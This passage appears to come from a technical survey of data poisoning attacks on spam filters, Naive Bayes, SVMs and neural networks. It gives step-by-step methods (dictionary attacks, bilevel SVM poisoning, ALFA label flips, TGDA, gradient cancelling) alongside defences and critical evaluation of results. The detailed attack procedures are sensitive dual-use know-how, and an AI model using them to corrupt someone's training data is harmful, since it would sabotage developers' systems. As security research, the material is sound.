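A poisoning rate of 1% understates the size of the attack, because each attack email contains a whole dictionary. At 2% of the messages, the longer Usenet attack contains about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, the Aspell attack contains 7 times as many, and the attack with the 25,000-word list contains 1.8 times as many.

A filter could therefore refuse to train on very long emails. Fewer than 1% of the legitimate emails in the corpus exceed 5,000 words, although its makers had removed many attachments. Nelson objects that an attacker could split the dictionary across several shorter emails. That is true, but the attacker would then need a much higher poisoning rate. With a 5,000-word limit, delivering 90,000 words once takes 18 emails, so the attacker would have to send 1,818 emails instead of 101. The effect on each word would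 also be a little weaker, because the extra emails increase the total amount of spam.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*, tested attack emails of ordinary length against a textbook Naive Bayes filter. They trained it on 15,977 emails from the same corpus and drew each attack email's words at random, in proportion to their frequency in legitimate mail. Accuracy dropped rapidly only beyond about 20,000 attack emails, or 125 for every 100 clean ones. Because these emails copy the word frequencies of legitimate mail, they can move the frequencies in spam towards those in legitimate mail but not past them. A dictionary attack uses "flocculate" as often as "meeting", so the rare word becomes far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster when they used only words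 that were more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

One defence fits two sets of word frequencies to the spam instead of one. The attack emails are grouped under the second set, which the filter discards if most of the emails grouped there look legitimate. When the attack arrived in a later batch of training mail, this defence kept accuracy at around 90% with up to 100,000 attack emails.

Nelson reproduces real emails from 2006 to 2010 that resemble dictionary attacks because they contain strings of unrelated words and advertise nothing. He thinks some may have been attacks on his colleagues' filters, but says too few arrived to poison a large commercial service.

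An attacker with access to stored data can change word counts without writing new messages. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes an attack that aims to make chosen words, such as "your", signal a legitimate message to a text-message filter. For texts containing the chosen word, the attack mostly deletes spam and duplicates legitimate messages. The filter used Bayesian logistic regression, which learns the weights of all the words together, but the same changes would also lower a word's spam score in SpamBayes.

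### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI, which rejects training emails based on their measured impact, and also a defence that leaves the attack emails in the training set but moves the filter's two score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds could separate them if spam still scores higher.

The dynamic-threshold defence trains SpamBayes on half of the training set and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, it then calculates

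g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t).

This is the share of the errors at t that are missed spam. The defence sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which narrows the "unsure" range.

In a preliminary test, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up 1% of the training set. The attack had pushed the scores of many legitimate emails into the normal range for spam, so a threshold high enough to keep those emails out of the spam folder was also above most spam scores. Users would no longer lose real messages in the spam folder, but they would have to sort nearly all their spam by hand.

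### Gaussian Naive Bayes

In SpamBayes, one email can add at most one to a word's count. Gaussian Naive Bayes has no such limit. It handles numerical features, such as the size of a file, by estimating the mean μ and variance σ² of each feature in each class and assuming that the values follow a bell curve. If poisoned samples with the value z make up a share ε of a class, then

new mean = μ + ε(z − μ)

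new variance = (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(z − μ)².

The mean moves in proportion to the distance between z and μ, but the variance grows with the square of that distance. Suppose a malware detector uses one feature, which averages 0 in harmless files and 4 in malicious ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the classes are equally common, the detector puts the boundary at 2 and flags 2.3% of harmless files. An attacker then adds 3 malicious files with a value of −16 for every 100 malicious files in the training set. The malicious class's mean falls only to 3.4, but its standard deviation rises to 3.5. This widens its bell curve so much that the detector flags anything above about 1.6 or below about −2.3, including about 6% of harmless files. It also misses fewer malicious files, so its total error rises less, from 2.3% to about 3.6%.

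Barreno and colleagues note that a mean is not robust to this kind of contamination. A median is much less sensitive to a few extreme values, and Nelson describes a similar replacement for the variance, which uses the median of the values' distances from their median. A developer can also reject impossible values, such as a negative file size. This limits how far away z can be, but the attacker can still add more samples at the edge of the permitted range.

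## Poisoning support vector machines with chosen points and flipped labels

One extreme sample can badly distort either a Gaussian Naive Bayes classifier or an SVM. SVM training also ends in an exact balance between samples, so an attacker who knows the conditions for that balance can calculate how a poisoned sample will change the boundary.

### The balance that training reaches

SVM training minimises the soft-margin objective

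½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), where f(x) = w·x + b.

At the minimum, each training sample has a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, which measures how strongly it pulls on the boundary. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the minimum of a constrained problem, link each weight to the sample's position:

- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is above 1, the sample is on the correct side and outside the margin, and its weight is 0. It is a reserve point.
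- If yᵢf(xᵢ) equals 1, the sample is exactly on the margin's edge, and its weight can be anything from 0 to C. It is a margin support vector if the weight is strictly between the two.
- If yᵢf(xᵢ) is below 1, the sample is inside the margin or misclassified, and its weight is C. It is an error support vector.

The weights of the positive samples must also have the same total as those of the negative samples, and w must equal Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Any SVM solution that meets all these conditions is optimal, so anyone can check a proposed solution with arithmetic instead of running the training.

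### One point that disables a classifier

Suppose the clean training set has four points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and −1 and positive labels at 1 and 2. With C = 1, training gives w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0 and classifies all four points correctly.

An attacker then adds a point at 5 with a negative label. The old boundary would now incur a hinge loss of 6 on this point alone. The new optimum is w = 0 and b = −1, so f(x) is −1 everywhere and the SVM classifies every input as negative. These weights satisfy the KKT conditions:

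| Point | Label | y·f(x) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | negative | 1 | C |
| −1 | negative | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | positive | −1 | C |
| 2 | positive | −1 | C |
| 5 (poisoned) | negative | 1 | C |

Each class has a total weight of 2C. The positive points contribute C + 2C = 3C to w and the negative ones contribute 2C − 5C = −3C, so w is zero. This holds for every value of C, so the developer can't prevent it by changing the penalty. Accuracy on the clean points falls from 100% to 50%.

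Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999) described this kind of collapse in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, seven years before the first known poisoning attack. They proved that adding a single point can reduce any SVM training problem to w = 0, and they warned that one outlier can have an arbitrarily large effect on the boundary. They did not expect such cases in practice. That is reasonable for naturally occurring data, but an attacker can place a point anywhere the system accepts one.

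The example overstates the danger in one respect, because its one poisoned point amounts to 25% of the four clean points, or 20% of the whole training set. The poisoned point also has to be far enough out. Any position from 4 upwards causes the same collapse, but at 3, with C = 1, the boundary moves only to 0.5 and all four clean points are still classified correctly. If the training set contained 25 copies of each clean point, a single poisoned point would have to lie at 148 or beyond. Its weight can't exceed C however large the training set is, so it can outweigh more clean points only by being further away. Rifkin and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the minimum distance grows with the size of the smaller class.

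A range check would reject a value of 148, so an attacker who has to pass one needs either more points or better-chosen ones.

### Choosing the point: a two-level problem

Finding the most harmful point is a two-level problem, which mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the position x_c of a poisoned point to make the loss on a set of validation samples as large as possible:

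maximise over x_c: Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)).

At the lower level, f is the SVM that minimises the soft-margin objective on the clean training data plus the poisoned point. To evaluate a position for that point, the attacker therefore has to work out what the SVM would learn with the point there. Trying every position is infeasible for a 784-pixel image, since even two brightness levels per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ candidates.

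Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, found a way to climb towards a good position instead:

1. Copy a sample from the class under attack and give the copy the other class's label. For example, copy a handwritten 7 and label it "1".
2. Train the SVM on the clean data and the copy, and sort the training samples into reserve points, margin support vectors and error support vectors.
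3. Use the KKT conditions to calculate how the solution would change if the copy moved slightly in any direction.
4. Move the copy a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the validation loss fastest.
5. Update the SVM and repeat from step 3 until the loss hardly rises any more.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that a small enough move leaves every sample in its group. Reserve points then keep a weight of 0 and error support vectors keep a weight of C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the value of b can change, and these changes have to keep each margin support vector exactly on the margin's edge and the two classes in balance. If Qᵢⱼ stands for yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), and Δ for a small change, then

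Σⱼ QᵢⱼΔαⱼ + yᵢΔb = −α_c ΔQᵢ_c for every margin support vector i

Σⱼ yⱼΔαⱼ = 0,

where j runs over the margin support vectors and c is the poisoned point. There are as many equations as unknowns, so solving them shows how the SVM would respond without retraining it for every possible direction.

The right-hand side contains α_c, the poisoned point's own weight. If the point moves so far into the class matching its label that it becomes a reserve point, α_c is zero, so moving it further changes nothing and the climb stops. The attack therefore starts with a mislabelled sample deep in the opposite class. The climb may also end at a local peak, a position better than those around it but not the best overall.

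### Curved boundaries

Many SVMs use a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two samples are, to draw curved boundaries. The kernel takes the place of the dot product x·x′ throughout the calculation. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which Biggio and colleagues write as

k(x, x′) = exp(−½γ‖x − x′‖²).

It equals 1 for identical samples and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

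The poisoned point enters the equations above only through its similarity to the other samples, so to attack an SVM with a different kernel, the attacker only has to replace the formula for how that similarity changes. Earlier attacks on kernel methods built their poison in the kernel's feature space, which is abstract and which the attacker can't reach directly. The 2012 attack changes the input itself, such as the pixels of a picture.

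The choice of kernel affects where a poisoning point does the most harm. In a test on artificial data with 25 samples per class and a linear kernel, the attack moved its point into a corner of the permitted area because the harm kept growing with distance. With an RBF kernel, a very distant point has almost no similarity to any clean sample, so it has almost no effect on the boundary near them.

### The MNIST results

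The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to separate 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 pictures, and the attacker had another 500 for validation. The test set for each pair had roughly 1,000 pictures of each digit.

In the example runs, one poisoned picture (a poisoning rate of 1%) raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run starts with an ordinary picture that has a wrong label, which does much less harm than the finished version. The attack also makes each picture look more like the digit it is falsely labeled as. The foot of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, and the lower part of the 9 becomes rounder, like an 8.

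When the researchers added poisoned pictures one after another and averaged over several runs, the error rose steadily with the amount of poison. It also varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. With 784 features and only 100 samples, many different boundaries probably fit the clean data about equally well, so one point can strongly affect which one training produces. The attack has less effect on larger training sets.

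*Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the software library SecML, applies the same method to a problem that is easier for the defender. The data have only two features, and the poisoned points must stay within the range of the validation data. Adding 20 poisoned points to 100 clean ones lowered the accuracy of an RBF SVM from 94% to 88%. That is six extra errors in a single run with 100 test samples, using 20 times as many poisoned points as the earlier experiment.

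### Flipping labels instead of moving points

If an attacker can only flip labels, the damage depends on which label they flip. With the four clean points, flipping the label of the point at 2 again makes the optimum w = 0 and b = −1 for every C, and the SVM misclassifies both of the truly positive points. Flipping the label of the point at 1 instead, with C = 1, puts the boundary between 1 and 2, and the SVM misclassifies only the point at 1. Flipping the label at 2 does more harm because the hinge loss grows with distance from the boundary.

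In larger datasets, the direction in which each flipped label shifts the boundary also matters. Random flips affect both classes in many different places, so their shifts largely cancel out. An attacker can choose flips that all tilt the boundary the same way.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is an early study of attacks that flip training labels. Its method generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the one that caused the most errors. It favoured samples that an SVM trained on clean data classified with confidence, and it chose flips in the two classes that together rotated the decision boundary.

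A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, framed choosing which labels to flip as a two-level problem with a limited budget. Labels can't change gradually as pixel values can, so solving the problem exactly means searching through combinations of labels. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. The researchers abandoned an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation after a month.

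Their practical method, ALFA, looks for labels that the clean SVM would consider badly wrong but a new SVM could fit easily. It makes a second copy of every training sample with the opposite label. For each copy, it calculates the loss ξᵢ under the clean SVM and the loss εᵢ under the new one, and then minimises

½‖w‖² + γ Σ qᵢ(εᵢ − ξᵢ),

where γ does the job of C and qᵢ indicates whether the copy is in the poisoned training set. ALFA first allows qᵢ to take any value from 0 to 1. It then alternates between choosing the best q for the current SVM and training the best SVM for the current q. This usually settles down within 5 to 10 rounds, and the attacker flips the labels with the highest values of qᵢ. For 300 samples, it took about three seconds.

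### How much worse chosen flips are

Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler strategies on ten public datasets. The first flips labels at random. "Nearest" flips the labels of the samples closest to the boundary, like a careless annotator who gets the hard cases wrong. "Furthest" flips the labels of those furthest from it, like a malicious annotator who mislabels the obvious cases. They measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM did no better than guessing. The table gives these numbers as percentages of the whole training set for three of the datasets, with 200 training samples.

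| Dataset and kernel | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna, linear | 42.5% | 51.6% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| gisette, linear | 47.0% | 61.8% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| satimage, linear | 45.4% | 70.3% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| dna, RBF | 40.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| gisette, RBF | 38.7% | 70.8% | 28.4% | 17.8% |
| satimage, RBF | 41.8% | 68.8% | 28.7% | 22.3% |

Linear SVMs withstand random label flips well. Across the ten datasets, random flips reduced them to guessing only when they affected between 37% and 47% of the labels. At 50%, the labels would carry no information. Nearest-first flips did even less damage, so an attacker who mislabels only borderline cases, where errors are easiest to excuse, tends to do the least harm.

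ALFA's advantage depends on the kernel. With an RBF kernel and 200 training samples, it needed the fewest flips on all ten datasets. With a linear kernel, it was the outright best on only four, and flipping the furthest samples often worked as well or better. On the dna dataset, even random flipping needed slightly fewer flips than ALFA. An attacker facing a linear SVM may therefore gain little from using ALFA over simpler methods.

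The smallest percentages of flipped labels in the study are misleading. On the covtype dataset, ALFA reduced an RBF SVM to guessing by flipping only 2.2% of 200 labels, but the clean SVM already seems to have misclassified more than a third of the test samples. With RBF kernels, the required percentage also rose with the size of the training set. On covtype, it rose from 1.4% of 100 labels (between one and two flips) to 3.9% of 300 (about twelve). For linear kernels, the percentage stayed roughly the same.

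The Munich and Cagliari researchers later combined their methods in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022). They trained on 500 samples from each of five datasets. When they flipped 20% of the labels, their four attacks pushed the error rate close to 50%, while random, nearest and furthest flips barely raised it to 30%. The strongest attack overall built up groups of flips that did more damage together, but it took much longer to run.

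The joint study also found that an RBF kernel's bounded values don't protect an SVM against label flips. Other researchers had recommended bounded kernels because they limit the influence of samples with extreme features, but an attacker who flips labels leaves the features unchanged. An RBF kernel may even make the attack more harmful, because its curved boundary can bend around a well-chosen group of wrong labels. In one test with 200 training samples, flipping 20 labels raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

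Defences designed for random errors can also fail against flips chosen by an attacker. The 2011 work on label noise included a correction that adjusts the SVM's kernel values to account for the expected flips. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that this correction assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected SVM coped with random flips, but its accuracy still fell sharply under ALFA.

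### The general formulation

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that the same approach works for many learning algorithms besides SVMs. Let D₀ be the clean training set, D the poisoned one and θ the parameters that training produces. The attacker solves

minimise over D: R(θ) + E(D, D₀), where θ minimises the training loss on D.

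R, the attacker's risk, measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. E, the effort, measures how much the attacker has changed the data. To lower overall accuracy, the attacker can set R to minus the loss on validation samples. The 2012 attack is an attempt to solve this problem with one added point and no penalty for effort. Alternatively, the attacker can choose the weights of a bad model as target parameters and set R to the distance between them and the trained weights.

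If the training loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima, and meets some technical conditions, the attacker can replace "θ minimises the training loss" with the KKT conditions. Two nested problems then become one problem with extra equations. Writing those equations as g(D, θ) = 0, with any multipliers included in θ, the implicit function theorem gives the response of the model to a small change in the data:

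∂θ/∂D = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂g/∂D.

The attacker changes the data slightly in the best direction, retrains and repeats. The 2012 attack uses the linear equations for Δα and Δb to find that direction.

Mei and Zhu tested this on an SVM that classified 1,600 wines as good or bad using 11 measurements. Their target was an SVM that relied almost entirely on alcohol content. They altered the measurements but not the labels, and reached the target with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. They measured success by distance to the target weights rather than lost accuracy, but a classifier that ignores most of the useful measurements would presumably make more mistakes.

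The form of the poison depends on how effort is defined. In a second example, they hid a warming trend in a century of records of how many days a lake was frozen each winter. The best attack altered every year's record a little when effort was the sum of the squared changes, but altered one record by a lot when it was the sum of the absolute changes. A defender who looks only for outliers would probably catch the single large change but could easily miss the many small ones. Later researchers built attacks specifically to pass outlier filters.

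Mei and Zhu left out label flips because their method needs quantities that can change gradually. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues handled label flips for SVMs with any kernel in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Like Mei and Zhu, they replaced the lower level with its KKT conditions. They then rewrote every product of a label and a weight as a set of linear inequalities, which is possible because a label can only be +1 or −1 and a weight must lie between 0 and C. Standard software can then find the worst set of flips exactly, whereas ALFA finds only a good one. The result also applies to very wide neural networks trained with a soft-margin loss, because they behave like SVMs with a particular kernel.

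### What the attacks assume

Exact search still takes a lot of computation. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the 2024 method is practical only for a few hundred training points. Their version is fast enough, under certain conditions, for standard image collections such as MNIST. But it considers one test input at a time, calculating how many flips would change the answer. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to choose a single set of flips for all inputs, and flips that change one answer may not change others. Adding up the results for separate inputs can therefore overstate the worst possible loss of accuracy.

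The classic experiments on SVMs also had only two classes. A common way to classify all ten digits is to train 45 SVMs, one for each pair, and choose the digit with the most votes. A poisoned picture labelled "1" would affect only the nine SVMs that involve the digit 1, so it would probably do less harm overall than it would to a single SVM that separates 7 from 1.

Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the exact training data. They admitted that this is generally unrealistic, but suggested an attacker could use similar data instead. The joint study of label flips also assumed perfect knowledge and left weaker attackers to future work. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* cites work from 2017 that extended label flips to models the attacker can't inspect.

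Biggio and colleagues describe two further obstacles for an outsider. The 2012 attack requires the poisoned sample to carry a particular label, but in a spam filter the users who receive the message may choose its label. The attack also produces only a list of feature values, which the attacker must turn into a usable sample. For handwritten digits, the list is almost the same as the image, because each feature is the brightness of one pixel. For email, the attacker would have to write a message that the filter converts into those values, and such a message may not exist.

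## Poisoning neural networks

An attacker can calculate how a poisoned sample will change an SVM because SVM training ends at an optimum that the KKT conditions describe exactly. Neural network training rarely reaches an exact optimum, so researchers needed other ways to predict how a change in the poison would affect the trained model. At a poisoning rate of 3%, a method from 2017 lowers a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.09 percentage points, and one from 2023 lowers it by 9.55 points. The larger figure depends on some assumptions that favor the attacker.

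### Why the SVM method fails

The training loss of a neural network isn't convex. It has many points where the gradient is zero, and training may approach a different one on each run. Developers also usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The equations in the SVM attack assume that the gradient is exactly zero, so they may give the attacker the wrong direction.

The number of weights is another obstacle. To predict the model's response, the attacker has to invert the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) attacked a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. The network had more than 450,000 weights, so its Hessian would have over 200 billion entries and take up about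 800 gigabytes of memory. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of weights, so doubling the weights would make it eight times as long.

The attacker also has to retrain the network to test each change to the poison. An attacker who wanted 1,000 poisoned images and adjusted each one 50 times would have to train the network 50,000 times. At ten minutes per run, that would take almost a year.

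An attacker can avoid these problems by freezing every layer except the last and attacking only that one, since a single layer with fixed inputs is a linear classifier. Koh and Liang did this in 2017. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to attack a network whose layers all learn from the poisoned data.

### Back-gradient optimisation

Back-gradient optimisation treats the trained weights as the result of T steps of gradient descent rather than as an optimum. Each step is a simple formula, so the final weights are a long but ordinary function of the poisoned sample. The attacker can differentiate that function with the chain rule, even if training stopped well short of an optimum.

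The chain rule needs the weights from every step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. The attacker therefore keeps only the final weights and runs the training backwards to recover the earlier ones:

1. Copy a training sample and change its label.
2. Train the network for T steps on the clean data and the copy.
3. Calculate how the loss on a set of validation samples would change with each final weight. Call this list of numbers d_w, and start a second list, d_x, at zero.
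4. Go back through the training one step at a time. At each step, add to d_x the effect that the poisoned sample had on the validation loss through that step, update d_w to match the earlier weights, and undo the step by adding back what gradient descent subtracted.
5. Move the poisoned sample a short distance in the direction of d_x, which raises the validation loss, and repeat from step 2.

If L is the training loss and η the step size, the updates in step 4 are

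d_x ← d_x − η d_w ∇ₓ∇_w L

d_w ← d_w − η d_w ∇²_w L.

In the second line, the Hessian appears only multiplied by a vector. A computer can get that product by comparing the gradients at two nearby sets of weights, without building the matrix. The whole calculation takes time proportional to T, which Muñoz-González and colleagues set between 60 and 200.

The attack worked well on small training sets. With 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error rate of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. The convolutional network's error rate barely rose when the researchers added 10 poisoned images to 1,000 pictures of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The same number of poisoned images raised the error rate of logistic regression, a linear classifier, from 2% to 4.3%.

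A poisoning rate of 1% is low, so this test doesn't prove that convolutional networks resist the attack. But higher rates take a lot of computation on large datasets, because the method optimises poisoned samples one at a time.

### Total gradient descent ascent

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) found a way to make thousands of poisoned samples at once. They treated the two-level problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the developer) responds.

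Their attack is called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), because the attacker climbs the "total" gradient, which includes the effect of retraining, while the developer's model descends its own training loss. If f is the loss on the clean and poisoned training data, ℓ the loss on the validation data, x the poison and w the weights, the total gradient is

Dₓℓ = −∇_wₓf · (∇²_w f)⁻¹ · ∇_w ℓ.

The last factor is the effect of the weights on the validation loss. The other two convert it into the effect of the poison on that loss, using the implicit function theorem, which Mei and Zhu also use. The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, but the attacker needs only the product of that inverse with ∇_w ℓ. The conjugate gradient method, which is standard, finds this product by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian itself.

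The attacker doesn't adjust the poisoned images directly. A second neural network, the generator, produces them all:

1. Train a classifier on the clean data, and train the generator to reproduce the training images.
2. Give the generator a batch of training images with their labels, and use its output as the poison.
3. Adjust the generator's weights by one step along the total gradient.
4. Train the classifier for 20 steps on the clean data and the new poison.
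5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 200 passes through the data.
6. Train a new classifier from scratch on the clean data and the final poison, and measure its test accuracy.

The attack leaves the labels unchanged, and the poisoned images look much like the originals, so it is a clean-label attack. The attacker trains one generator to make all the poisoned images, so the running time doesn't depend on how many there are.

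The total gradient is exact only when the classifier has reached an optimum, so after 20 steps it is an approximation. The classifier's response still matters. When the researchers left out step 4, a three-layer network lost only 0.02 points of accuracy instead of 1.50.

The attack also fails if the attacker maximises the training loss instead of the validation loss. The poisoned images are part of the training data, so they can raise that loss by being hard to learn, without affecting other images. In a test of this version, the accuracy of a convolutional network rose by 0.42 points.

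### Gradient cancelling

The same three researchers then dropped the two-level problem altogether. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, start by choosing a bad model and then look for poison that would make training stay there. Their method, gradient cancelling, refines an earlier attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang that used the KKT conditions:

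1. Train a model on the clean data. Then change its weights directly, in the direction that raises its loss, to get the target parameters.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the clean data at the target parameters. It isn't zero, so training on clean data alone would pull the weights away from the target.
3. Copy a random selection of training samples, keeping their labels.
4. Calculate the average gradient of the copies at the target parameters, and change the features of the copies so that the two gradients come closer to cancelling.
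5. Repeat step 4, which the researchers did for 1,000 passes.

If g_clean and g_poison are the two average gradients and ε is the poisoning rate, the attacker minimises

½‖g_clean + ε g_poison‖².

When this reaches zero, the gradients from the clean samples and the poison cancel, so gradient descent would leave the weights unchanged. The target stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain anything until the poison is finished.

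At a poisoning rate of 3%, g_poison has to be about 33 times as large as g_clean, because there are 33 clean samples for every poisoned one. Extreme feature values are a simple way to get a large gradient. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradient for each weight is the feature value multiplied by the output error, so a pixel 100 times as bright can produce a gradient up to 100 times as large.

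A less accurate target generally takes more poison to reach. If the weights may change by up to half their original size, the target version of the convolutional network loses 24.78 points of accuracy. If they may change by up to their full size, it loses 86.15 points. Lu and colleagues used the milder target for the two neural networks they tested on MNIST.

Even perfect cancellation only makes the target a point where training could stop. A neural network has many such points, and training from a random start may end at another one. To find out whether the attack works, the attacker has to train a new model.

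### Results at a 3% poisoning rate

The 2022 and 2023 papers used the full MNIST collection, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training in ten classes. The 2023 paper added TinyImageNet, with 100,000 training photographs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are deeper convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers.

The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered test accuracy by. Gradient matching is an attack on single inputs that Lu and colleagues adapted for comparison. It points the poison's gradients in a direction that would make the model unlearn the clean data, but it doesn't match the size of the clean data's gradients. A dash means the papers give no result.

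| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA | Gradient matching | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 |
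| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | – | – | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 |

Label flips barely lower the neural networks' accuracy. Lu and colleagues chose them by a fixed rule that replaces each digit y with 10 − y, so these weren't the most harmful flips possible. The rule leaves every 5 with its correct label. But in another test, they added as many flipped images as there were clean ones, and the convolutional network still lost only 0.07 points. A network can tolerate that many wrong labels if they are spread over all the other digits, because the correct label is still the most common one for each shape. If every mislabelled 3 had the label "7", the two labels would be equally common for that shape, and the network would have little basis for choosing between them.

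On the convolutional network, back-gradient optimisation lowered accuracy only slightly more than label flips did, and it took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. TGDA took 75 hours and lowered accuracy twelve times as much as back-gradient optimisation. On CIFAR-10, back-gradient optimisation was too slow to run, and TGDA needed 162 hours on eight graphics processors to attack ResNet-18.

TGDA raises the convolutional network's error rate on MNIST from 0.87% to 1.98% and ResNet-18's on CIFAR-10 from 5.05% to 10.59%. Lu and colleagues conclude that MNIST is harder to poison. The increase on MNIST is smaller in percentage points, but both error rates slightly more than double. Gradient cancelling raises them to 10.42% and 18.78%, twelve times and almost four times the original rates.

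On MNIST, TGDA never lowers a network's accuracy by as many percentage points as the percentage of poison added. Gradient cancelling lowers the accuracy of every model in the table by at least twice as much as TGDA does. At this poisoning rate, it still falls well short of its target losses of 24.78 points for the convolutional network and 21.69 for ResNet-18.

### What the largest losses depend on

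For the gradient cancelling results in the table, the poisoned images could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the images to the range of the real data, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 points to 5.87. The accuracy loss fell from 6.10 points to 3.25 for the three-layer network and by about half, to 11.28 points, for logistic regression.

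The clipped figures are more realistic for attacks by most outsiders. An ordinary image file stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so someone who uploads a picture can't make a pixel brighter than white. To insert larger values, the attacker would need access to the data after a script has converted the files into numbers. An insider might have that access, but a simple range check would catch the poison. Even with clipping, gradient cancelling does several times as much damage as TGDA.

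A good target matters as much as the cancelling. When Lu and colleagues used a much weaker target, the convolutional network that TGDA had produced with as many poisoned images as clean ones, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by only 0.98 points at a 3% poisoning rate, slightly less than TGDA did on its own.

Halving all the weights of the original target instead raised the loss from 9.55 points to 12.03. In a linear classifier, halving the weights leaves every answer the same but makes the model less confident, and the attacker can reach this less confident version with less poison. The attack can therefore cause a loss of more than 9.55 points, even on the same network.

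**Knowledge of the model and data.** In the main tests, the attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be realistic. An outsider might know the data if the developer uses a public collection, but probably wouldn't know exactly how the developer trains the model.

An attacker who doesn't know the type of model can design the poison against a substitute. When Lu and colleagues tried this with TGDA, the choice of substitute made a large difference. Poison designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, a quarter of the drop from poison designed for that network. Poison designed against the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as a direct attack, and logistic regression's by 3.22, slightly more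 than a direct attack.

By contrast, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison they made for a convolutional network with back-gradient optimisation affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did. They used only ten poisoned images and changed them very little, so the two experiments don't directly contradict each other. For attacks on single inputs, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that using substitute models severely reduces the attacks' performance. The attacker in the TGDA test still had the victim's exact training data, so the test doesn't show how well the poison would work for someone who had to guess both the model and the data.

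Older attacks look much stronger on the small training sets in their original papers than on full datasets. Muñoz-González and colleagues almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression on MNIST with fewer than 60 poisoned images, but they used only 1,000 clean training images. On the full dataset, at about half that poisoning rate, the same method raised the error rate by only a third, from 7.65% to 10.18%.

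Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks, back-gradient optimisation and the 2012 SVM attack, on the digits 1 and 7 to separate the effect of training-set size from that of the poisoning rate. They kept the rate at 3% and varied the number of training images. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew. More clean data probably rules out most of the alternative boundaries that allowed a single poisoned image to lower accuracy so much in the small 2012 experiment.

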